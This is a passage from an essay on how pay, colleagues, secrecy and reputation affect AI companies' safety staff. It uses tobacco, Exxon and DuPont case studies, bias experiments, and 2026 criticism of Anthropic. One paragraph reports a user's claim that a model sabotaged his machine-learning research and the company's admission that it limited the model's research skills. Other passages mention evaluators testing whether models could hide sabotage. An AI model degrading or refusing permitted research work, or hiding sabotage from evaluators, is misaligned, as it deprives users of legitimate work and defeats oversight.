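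The reviewers also found that the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched the studies' own results less often, although only six papers had data on this. Similarly, every test score in an AI company's launch report could be accurate while the summary at the front is more favorable than the scores justify. Barnes and Bero's method would work on AI too. A researcher could collect reviews of how well a safety technique works and compare the conclusions of authors with and without ties to the companies that use it.

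### Exxon's accurate forecasts

Exxon employed its own climate scientists, who worked on the question that threatened its business. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects all 16 known temperature forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed publications. Twelve of the forecasts came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic colleagues.

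Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed and found that 10 of the 16 matched, within the uncertainty in both. The number rose to 12 when they adjusted for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. Depending on the method of counting, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as that of independent scientists.

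Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming the temperature won't change. Exxon's own models averaged 72% to 75%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

The company's leaders, however, publicly questioned climate science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In a 2005 television interview he brought up sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still describing the main causes of climate change as uncertain.

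Two of the three researchers had given expert help to people suing oil companies over climate change, so they weren't neutral about Exxon. But anyone can check their calculations by comparing an old graph with later temperatures.

Exxon's scientists were freer to publish than those in Philip Morris's German laboratory, and their most accurate forecast appeared in a scientific publication in 1985. But few voters or legislators read papers on climate modelling, while the chief executive could address the public on television. A scientist in this position can publish everything she finds and still have no say over what the company says publicly about it. Her work may even help the company plan for a warmer world while it tells others that the science is unsettled.

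### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is the usual example of a company that listened. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence wasn't good enough.

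In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production in half by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that he still refused to go further. On 15 March, an expert panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned, including over the populated Northern Hemisphere. Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, was a member of the panel. Nine days after the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

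The flattering explanation is that DuPont's executives trusted a scientist who advised them, so they believed the findings and kept their promise. A less flattering one is that the decision had become profitable. The treaty was going to restrict CFCs whatever DuPont did, and the company was ahead of many rivals in developing substitutes, which would be more expensive for customers. A complete ban would force customers to switch to substitutes, and rivals that had none to sell would lose those customers.

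The dates suggest that both explanations are partly right. The treaty and the work on substitutes already existed when the chief executive wrote to the senators, so they don't explain why he changed his mind within three weeks. The panel's report probably does. But DuPont's scientists had followed the ozone research for years without changing the company's position, and it's hard to believe that the company would have acted so quickly if it had had nothing else to sell. The report seems to have determined the timing of DuPont's decision, while regulation and substitutes made it affordable.

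### Why DuPont acted and the others didn't

| | Tobacco companies | Exxon | DuPont in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control of publication** | Executives and lawyers kept some damaging studies secret | Scientists published some forecasts, but executives contradicted them | An outside panel published the findings |
| **Independent confirmation** | Strong by the 1960s | Academic and government forecasts agreed with Exxon's | Strong, with a company scientist on the panel |
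| **Cost of acting** | Most of the business | Most of the business | A small part of the business, with substitutes on the way |

Outsiders confirmed the danger in all three cases, so independent confirmation alone can't explain the difference. Executives may be more likely to accept such confirmation when their company's own scientist takes part. DuPont's executives could ask McFarland whether the panel had done its work properly, and they could hardly dismiss him as an activist.

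Control of publication mattered a great deal in the tobacco industry, where secrecy delayed other scientists' work. It mattered less at Exxon because the company's papers mostly agreed with what academics were publishing.

The cases differ most clearly in how much the company stood to lose by acting on the findings. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company. A cigarette company that accepted its advisers' opinion would have had to admit that its main product was killing its customers, and it had no safe cigarette to sell instead. Three famous cases can't prove a general rule, and people remember them partly because they are extreme. But they suggest that outsiders can predict very little about what a company will do with its scientists' findings from how good those scientists are.

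### Where AI safety staff differ

Warner had to write to the tobacco advisers to find out what they thought. Many AI safety staff and some executives say openly that their company's technology could be catastrophic. The philosopher who joined Anthropic had already published his estimate of the danger. An AI company with such employees can't easily use them to suggest that experts see no danger.

An AI company can use its safety researchers to suggest that it is managing the danger well. That could be true, but outsiders have as much trouble checking it as they had checking the tobacco industry's sincerity. Warning openly about the danger may make the claim more convincing, because people tend to trust a company that admits its product is dangerous. An AI safety researcher can therefore be completely open about the risk and still be in a position similar to that of the tobacco industry's board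 members, if she privately thinks the company's precautions are inadequate and never says so.

AI safety staff also have more influence over the product than the Council's grantees did. An evaluator can find a flaw that an engineer fixes within days, whereas a tobacco-funded biologist studying cell receptors couldn't make cigarettes safer.

On the other hand, a safety researcher at an AI company studies the product itself, so her employer has more reason to control what she publishes. That makes her work closer to the lawyers' special projects, or to Exxon's modelling, than to the Council's grants. A company can also steer safety research without suppressing anything. It might generously fund work to stop models giving rude or embarrassing answers, and leave nobody free to study whether its next model would be safe to train. Everyone's results would still be honest, and the safety department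 would look large and busy to outsiders.

Independent confirmation is harder to get for AI than it was for tobacco or oil. Epidemiologists didn't need a tobacco company's permission to count smokers' deaths, and outsiders could check Exxon's forecasts against measured temperatures. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they need the company's cooperation to test one that only its employees use. If an evaluator finds something alarming in such a model and the company disagrees, there may be nobody outside the company who can tell which of them is right.

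How much a company loses by acting on its safety staff's advice depends on what they ask for. An AI company that blocks questions about pathogens irritates a few biologists, but it gives up less than DuPont did. Not training a more powerful model could lose the company its place in the market, which is closer to asking Exxon to leave the oil in the ground. With equally good evidence, the same researcher should expect to win the first argument much more often than the second, unless governments impose the same limit on the company's rivals.

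## How pay, colleagues and secrecy affect insiders' judgement

A safety researcher may change her mind about what is worth arguing about after she joins an AI company. Three years later, she may worry much less about the company than its outside critics do. She may have learned something reassuring that they don't know, but there are less flattering explanations. The company may have hired her because she was never very worried, and she may lose money if it slows down. She also spends most of her time with people who believe in the company, and confidentiality rules may stop her from checking her views with outsiders.

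Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. Paying a safety employee in cash rather than equity, for example, wouldn't change who her colleagues are.

### Who joins and who stays

80,000 Hours tells candidates that most employees who praise their company's social impact are being honest, but warns that companies select people who believe in the company's decisions. Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models is unlikely to apply to a company that builds them. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to apply for other roles, which could leave fewer worried people on the safety teams.

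Resignations can have the same effect. Suppose a company has 50 worried employees and 50 relaxed ones, and each year 25% of the worried ones and 5% of the relaxed ones leave. After three years, about 21 worried and 43 relaxed employees remain. The worried share has fallen from a half to a third, although nobody has changed their mind. A newcomer who asked around might wrongly conclude that people worry less as they get to know the company.

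In early 2026 Anthropic let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at $350 billion. *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (SightsIn Plus, 2026) reports that they sold less than investors had expected and attributes this to optimism. That fits the idea that people who believe in the company stay, but some staff may have kept their shares for tax reasons or to give more away later. Asking the same employees about AI risk when they join and again a few years later would be a much better test.

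### What happens when researchers choose people's sides

Experiments can rule out selection by assigning people to a side. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

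The gap is modest, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 27. But nobody earned anything by approving the accounts, and there was no real client to please. The auditors also had reason to be careful. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

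In a second experiment, people in groups of four played the buyer and seller of an invented company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side. Each agent then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the figure a panel of experts had chosen, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents had a financial reason to be accurate, so they probably believed their own figures.

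Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a fixed fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and others could hope for more work from their client. These differences did not clearly affect the private valuations. In a third experiment every agent got a fixed fee, and the two sides' valuations were still about $5 million apart, so working for one side seems to have been enough to create the gap.

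This doesn't show that money is harmless. The second experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay scheme, too few to detect a moderate effect, and they were playing for a few dollars. Someone with millions of dollars in shares might respond differently.

People also had a poor sense of their own bias. Buyers' agents in the second experiment thought their role had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

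Bargaining experiments support the same conclusion. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as the two sides in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then had half an hour to settle while their legal fees mounted. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $22,000 more than the defendants', and 9 of 26 pairs failed to settle.

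Before making their guesses, the other 23 pairs read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell to under $5,000, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier research, just telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to have it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

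Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively. An evaluator and an outside critic could therefore read the same test report on an AI model and each sincerely think it supported their side. This is most likely when the results are ambiguous, as the auditors' cases were. Results near the threshold in a safety framework are often ambiguous too.

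### What a six-month delay could cost an employee

Much more money is at stake at AI companies than in any of these experiments. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's wealth at over $40 million and counts at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more.

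Most of this wealth is still on paper. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, about a fifth lower.

A hypothetical evaluator at a listed AI company earns $400,000 a year and has 100,000 shares, worth $100 each. Her tests suggest that the next model might be able to hide sabotage, and she is deciding whether to recommend a six-month delay. If a delay cut the share price by 15%, she would lose $1.5 million, nearly four years' salary.

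Her advice may only make a delay more likely, though. If it raised the chance from 30% to 50%, giving it would cost her an expected $300,000 (20% of $1.5 million). She would lose less if the price recovered before she sold, but she can't count on that. Nearly all the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to other people.

Resigning would cost her much more. Suppose 40,000 of her shares are unvested, which means she gets them only if she stays. She would lose $4 million by leaving today, and she would not recover it if the share price later rose. 80,000 Hours says that some people stay longer than they think they should because of such "golden handcuffs". So the money may have less effect on her judgement of a model than on whether she stays once she has made that judgement.

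Sale restrictions prolong her conflict of interest because she can't make herself less dependent on the share price until they end. Investors may welcome the restrictions because they stop employees from selling too many shares at once. Anthropic considered longer restrictions than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Once the restrictions end, she can sell her vested shares and invest in something unrelated to AI, but she has to do this before she learns of an unannounced delay, because trading on that knowledge would be illegal.

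The people who make the final decision have far more money at stake. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. All their shares were therefore worth about $140 billion, and a 15% fall would cost them an average of $3 billion each, before any donations.

### Should someone who shapes a model's character own shares?

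When the philosopher mentioned earlier announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares. The reader thought anyone shaping a model's character should make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum if they concluded that further training was unsafe.

The philosopher agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he wanted the option of donating the money, and cared about his family, his own security and his freedom to change careers. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. He also pointed out that a cash salary can distort judgement too, since an employee may keep quiet to protect it.

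Another Anthropic employee with shares defended accepting them. This person had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about the share price while doing so. A third person replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

Moore and colleagues' experiments partly support both sides of this exchange. Their agents badly underestimated their own bias, so an employee's failure to notice bias is weak evidence of its absence. But the employee also said that other pressures mattered more than pay, including colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, and the appeal of knowing things outsiders don't. In the experiments, too, the agents' pay scheme made no clear difference, while the side they worked for had a large effect.

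Another commenter suggested that owning shares could make an employee more persuasive inside the company. Colleagues may listen more to someone who can say that a delay will hurt her as much as them than to someone with nothing to lose. The commenter thought this wouldn't work with the public, who find it hard to tell what is in a company's interest.

Some staff try to reduce the conflict by promising their shares to charity. One of the employees in the discussion had made a legally binding pledge to donate half. The founders' pledge is weaker because it is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's own filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

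Even a binding pledge may leave much of the conflict of interest in place. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the value of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price, and that the company matches some employees' donations by up to three to one. Suppose the invented evaluator pledges half of her $10 million in shares and her company adds three shares for each of hers. Her charities can then expect $20 million, and a 15% fall in the share price would cost them $3 million, twice what she would have lost by keeping all her shares. If she cares about her charities as much as herself, the pledge has made it harder for her to recommend a delay.

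### What secrecy keeps insiders from hearing

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. According to 80,000 Hours, the agreements also barred people who signed from admitting that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. Anthropic has also been criticised over secret non-disparagement agreements.

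These agreements could mislead people still at OpenAI as well as the public. An employee losing faith in its leaders might have asked a former colleague why she had left. The former colleague could have lost a lot of money by answering frankly, and she couldn't explain why she was being vague. The employee would have heard less criticism than there was, and wouldn't have known to allow for this.

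Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply, and some are necessary. For example, an evaluator shouldn't publish a method for getting a model to help with a weapon. But the same rules may prevent her from asking an outside expert whether a strange result is alarming. The philosopher negotiated fairly generous terms before he joined Anthropic. He needs its approval to publish about his work there, but can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. These terms give him more freedom to share his general opinions than the facts he learns at work, which outsiders can't get elsewhere.

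The evidence on how secrecy affects judgement is weaker than the evidence on how taking sides does. The OpenAI case shows that a company could silence people, but we don't know how many employees would have changed their minds if former colleagues had spoken freely.

Inside knowledge can also give someone good reason to change her mind. An evaluator who has watched a model fail at a hundred attempts to sabotage code may reasonably worry less than a critic who hasn't seen them. She could test her new view by writing down the evidence that changed her mind and asking whether it would persuade a sceptical expert who was allowed to see it. If she can't name any, her colleagues may have influenced her more than the evidence did.

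Some people who join remain as alarmed as they were before, at least in public. The philosopher repeated his warnings when he took the job, and several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it will be safe. This is good evidence that the companies don't convert or silence everybody. But a general warning about AI does an employer little harm, and some people even take it for advertising. Recommending that the company delay its next model is a harder test of independence.

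### Why admitting a conflict may not help

An evaluator could disclose her shareholding whenever she gave an opinion, so that listeners could allow for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this idea with jars of coins. Student advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to other students, who saw it for only about ten seconds before guessing. The guessers always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

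| | Adviser gains from an accurate guess | Adviser gains from a high guess, and the guesser doesn't know | Adviser gains from a high guess, and the guesser knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the guesser knew about their conflict. They may have felt that a guesser who had been warned could look after himself, or they may have expected him to discount their advice. Guessers did discount it, but not by enough. The jars were worth $18.16 on average and people tended to guess too low, which probably explains why hidden conflicts didn't increase the average error.

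*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports similar results for house prices. It also describes an experiment in which advisers could win a prize by steering people towards the worse of two lotteries. Among people who got this bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser hid the conflict and 81% when the adviser admitted it. The second group trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that might imply the adviser was corrupt. A manager who works with an evaluator every day might feel the same discomfort about rejecting the evaluator's advice.

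Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. An evaluator who owns shares in the company probably believes what she says, so her listeners have no deliberate lie to detect.

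Evidence from medicine on disclosure is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A later federal law had little effect on drug companies' average payments to doctors, and led to higher payments to fewer of them. Disclosure is still worthwhile because outsiders are entitled to know about conflicts of interest, but it is a poor substitute for removing them.

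### Which precautions have evidence behind them

Writing down the weaknesses in one's own position takes little effort and has the best direct support, from Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment. An evaluator could list the ways her tests might miss a dangerous ability before she sees the results, and a manager could do the same for the launch plan. The experiment was small and lasted half an hour, so it gives little reason to expect the habit to undo years of loyalty to an employer.

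Deciding in advance when to resign is similar, because it makes people consider unwelcome evidence before they have a strong reason to dismiss it. But this is an argument by analogy, and good conditions for resigning are hard to write. Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, said he couldn't name a test result that would make him stop developing a model. He said he would want no part in developing a very dangerous model that showed clear signs of trying to do harm, but in less clear cases he would first ask what stopping could achieve.

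A condition for leaving may be easier to apply if it is about the company's conduct than if it is about how dangerous a model is. For example, an evaluator might decide to leave if the company twice launches a model after her team has said in writing that it needs more time for testing. She could give a copy of this condition to a friend outside the company without revealing anything confidential.

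80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, and there is some indirect evidence for this. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to biased advice when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict of interest. But this worked only when people knew which adviser had the conflict, the biased advice was clearly biased, and they received both pieces of advice together. A friend who hears about a launch months later and can't see the test results will be much less useful.

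People in the lottery experiments were also less likely to follow bad advice if they had a cooling-off period or could choose out of the adviser's sight. A safety employee whose manager wants her to sign a launch report could insist on taking a day away from the office to think about it.

Savings can help a safety employee act on a decision to leave, though they can't correct a bias she doesn't notice. They help most if she keeps them out of AI shares, which might all fall together if the industry slowed down. She should also avoid a mortgage she could pay only by staying.

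Paying safety staff entirely in cash would remove their direct stake in the share price. The company would need to replace the full value of the shares, or people would earn more by working on making models more powerful. This seems worth doing for anyone who can delay a launch, if only because outsiders could verify it. But cash pay probably wouldn't make an evaluator neutral, since the agents in Moore and colleagues' study took their client's side even for a fixed fee. The auditors in that study were stricter when they worked for an investor, which suggests it would also help if some evaluators worked for someone other than the company whose model they are testing.

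## How employing safety staff affects trust in a company

Even an evaluator with sound judgement can add to the risk if her presence makes people trust the company more than they should. Whether this happens depends on whose trust is involved, though critics often treat the effect as obvious. Recruits, investors, customers and legislators want different things from an AI company, and some of them may not care whether it has safety staff.

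### Recruits

An engineer who would never work for a careless AI company might accept an offer after meeting a safety team she admires. If her job is to make models more capable, the safety team's presence has helped speed up development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. By his account, a rival that has heard this about five times gets sick of it and soon has a team working on the same practice.

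Amodei has an obvious reason to believe this, and recruits may give a new employer flattering reasons for joining. But it fits the company's history. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Later recruits may be different. *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Amodei has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money. That is likely, given how rich the early employees have become.

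### Investors

An investor who mainly wants a return could like safety staff for preventing expensive accidents or dislike them for delaying products. Anthropic's 2026 share offering doesn't show which matters more. The company raised a record $81.3 billion after warning buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", but investors could have bought shares because of its growth alone, regardless of its reputation for safety.

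Anthropic also told investors in its IPO filing that its views on safety might lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence that investors were worried.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to put pressure on the company. Those investors would be happiest with a safety team that reassures customers and never delays a launch, which is almost exactly what Gamson calls co-optation.

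### Customers

A hospital manager choosing between two AI products might prefer the one with the longer safety report, partly because she could point to it if something went wrong. Patients seem to want something else. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, found that people wanted doctors to check AI-written summaries before patients saw them, and wanted it to be clear who was responsible for errors. Testing done months earlier by an evaluator at the developer's office doesn't meet either request.

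Customers who notice safety work may do so because it gets in their way. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) describes a user who thought Anthropic's models were sabotaging his machine-learning research and built a tool that sent the work to rival companies' models instead. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degraded answers about AI research while the model was in use, but said it had limited some of the newest model's AI research skills during training.

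*Trust in AI* (2024), a research review, warns that users may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines. If so, a safety team that customers think is just for show could harm the company more than having no team.

### Legislators

Safety and policy staff could make legislators more willing to take a company's advice, or less willing to regulate it. In October 2026, after a draft AI bill written by Anthropic had circulated in Washington, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said it had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices because policymakers wanted to see its proposals in the form of a bill. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and objects that the company was offering Congress a poor starting point.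 In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judges that the bill wasn't clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

This shows that Anthropic had access, but not why. The offices may have trusted its safety experts, or they may have wanted to hear from one of the world's most valuable companies. Its reputation for safety could also put off a legislator who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, which is the backlash Anthropic warned investors about.

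Surveys can't easily show whether a company's safety staff change people's views on regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined whether Americans' trust in AI companies predicts their support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced AI. But even a strong link could arise because people who like technology both trust the companies and oppose bans, whether or not safety staff influenced them.

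### The public

Most survey evidence on public trust is about institutions in general. In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), 76% of respondents thought national laws on ethical standards were important for trust in AI, and 67% trusted universities and research centres to ensure AI was beneficial. These answers suggest that outside rules and experts reassure people, though respondents were not asked to compare them with a company's own experts.

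An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer, though it is about a different subject. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that the company's largest model had experiences of its own. The researchers told some participants that there were safeguards, told others that there were none, and did not mention safeguards to a control group. They then measured support and opposition.

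| What members of the public read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 34% |
| There were safeguards | 48% | 30% |
| There were no safeguards | 21% | 60% |

In an experiment about a hypothetical AI with feelings, safeguards raised support slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance, while their absence halved it. People may have assumed that a large company would have some safeguards. If they think about safety teams in the same way, hiring one would gain a company little public trust and closing one could lose it a lot. But an experiment about such an AI is only a rough guide to how people see safety teams.

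There is very little direct evidence on how employing safety staff affects trust in an AI company. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, mentions work on algorithm audits and certification labels. Experiments that change only whether an AI company has a safety team, an ethics board or a safety report are hard to find, if any exist. Claims that safety staff greatly increase trust in these companies rest mostly on common sense and the companies' own behaviour.

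Researchers could test the claim for each audience:

| Audience | What would suggest that safety staff make no difference |
|---|---|
| Recruits | Worried candidates accept offers just as often after a well-known safety team leaves |
| Investors | The share price moves no more than usual when a safety leader resigns unexpectedly |
| Customers | Buyers shown the same product and price choose it equally often with and without a safety report |
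| Legislators | Companies of similar size get the same meetings and the same votes whether or not they have safety staff |
| The public | People who read about a company's safety team trust it no more than people who don't |

Even these results would need careful interpretation. After a safety leader resigns, investors' fear of an accident might push the share price down while their expectation of faster launches pushes it up. The two effects could cancel out, making investors appear indifferent.

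### Why a safety team is a weak signal

How much people should trust a company for having safety staff depends on how many careless companies have them too. A costly signal is an act that gives outsiders information about a company because a careless one would be unlikely to accept the burden.

Suppose there are 100 careful AI companies and 100 careless ones. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company should think there is a 50% chance that it is careful. Suppose also that 95 of the careful companies and 80 of the careless ones have a safety team, and 30 of the careful ones and three of the careless ones have cancelled a profitable release on safety grounds.

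| What the outsider sees | Careful companies | Careless companies | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety team | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| No safety team | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| A cancelled release | 30 | 3 | 91% |
| No cancelled release | 70 | 97 | 42% |

Seeing a safety team should barely change the outsider's mind, because only 95 of the 175 companies with one, about 54%, are careful. A cancelled release is much better evidence, since 30 of the 33 companies that cancelled one are careful. Having no safety team is a bad sign, so the people in the experiment who reacted strongly to missing safeguards may have been reasoning quite well.

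A safety team is weaker evidence that a company is careful when more careless companies have one. If Amodei's recruits shame another 15 careless companies into setting up safety teams, 95 careful companies and 95 careless ones will have a team, and outsiders won't be able to judge whether a company is careful by whether it has one. This could still be good for the world, because the new teams might find real flaws, but recruits would then need some other way to tell the companies apart.

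Companies can also fake an expensive sacrifice. Suppose another 12 careless companies cancel products that were going to fail anyway and say they did it for safety. Then only 30 of the 45 companies that appear to have made a sacrifice, or 67%, are careful. To avoid being fooled, an outsider needs to know whether the product would have made money and whether the company really dropped it for safety.

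By this standard, Anthropic's record is suggestive but hard to check. Amodei wrote that the company had given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This would be a strong signal if outsiders could see how much it gave up and for what. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agrees that it has sometimes done good things at substantial cost. Limiting a model's research skills visibly annoys customers, but a company could also have commercial reasons not to help them do AI research.

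Giving up control can also be a costly signal. An oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, which is more control than most founders would give up. But the founders have given up less than it seems, because all seven of them could dissolve the trust with the backing of a majority of voting shareholders.

When the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. A careless chief executive could have made the same promise just as easily. The promise will become informative if the company delays a valuable model for months while its rivals release theirs.

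### The case against Anthropic

Critics have accused Anthropic most forcefully of borrowing trust from its safety staff. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Many people who worried about AI welcomed the new company. Prominent figures in the field encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy sympathisers invested in its early funding rounds.

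Some critics argue that this support helped Anthropic become large enough to do without it, and that people who wanted AI to be safer had therefore helped create another competitor in the AI race. By 2023 the company was telling new investors that it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best one then available.

Their early support seems to have mattered, but nobody knows how much. Several of the founders had worked on GPT-3, the language model that came before ChatGPT, so ordinary investors might have backed them anyway, perhaps later or with less money. The argument also applies much better to people who supported the company in 2021 than to an evaluator who joins in 2026, when the company already has thousands of employees and public shareholders.

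*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also said it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

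*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the more specific charges in the Center's own announcement. The Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Christopher Kutz, who formulated the Complicity Principle. Campaigners for a pause in AI development signed alongside people who want it to go as fast as possible. This range is impressive, but it makes the signatures harder to interpret, because an accelerationist who thinks Anthropic's warnings are a bid for power and a campaigner who thinks the company ignores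 its own warnings can both sign the same sentence.

Outsiders can check whether the company changed its pledges and what it told investors, but it is much harder to check whether safety branding won it money or staff. The statement doesn't include any measurement of this effect. Not all critics agree that the branding continues. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

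Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement point by point. Ten days later, in response to broader criticism, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision. The spokesperson said it had tried to create a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and by getting companies to compete on safety.

This reply supports the signatories' account more than it seems to, because a company that competes on safety is supposed to attract customers and staff through its reputation for safety, which is roughly what the signatories call courting them. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic has earned that reputation. Its safety staff can't settle the disagreement by being sincere, but they could help by getting the company to publish enough for outsiders to judge.

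### Can an insider refuse to lend trust?

In September 2026, two months before the statement, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee while trying not to vouch for the company. Christiano is an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As a director he isn't an employee, but he faces the same problem as a famous safety hire, because his name may reassure people whatever he does.

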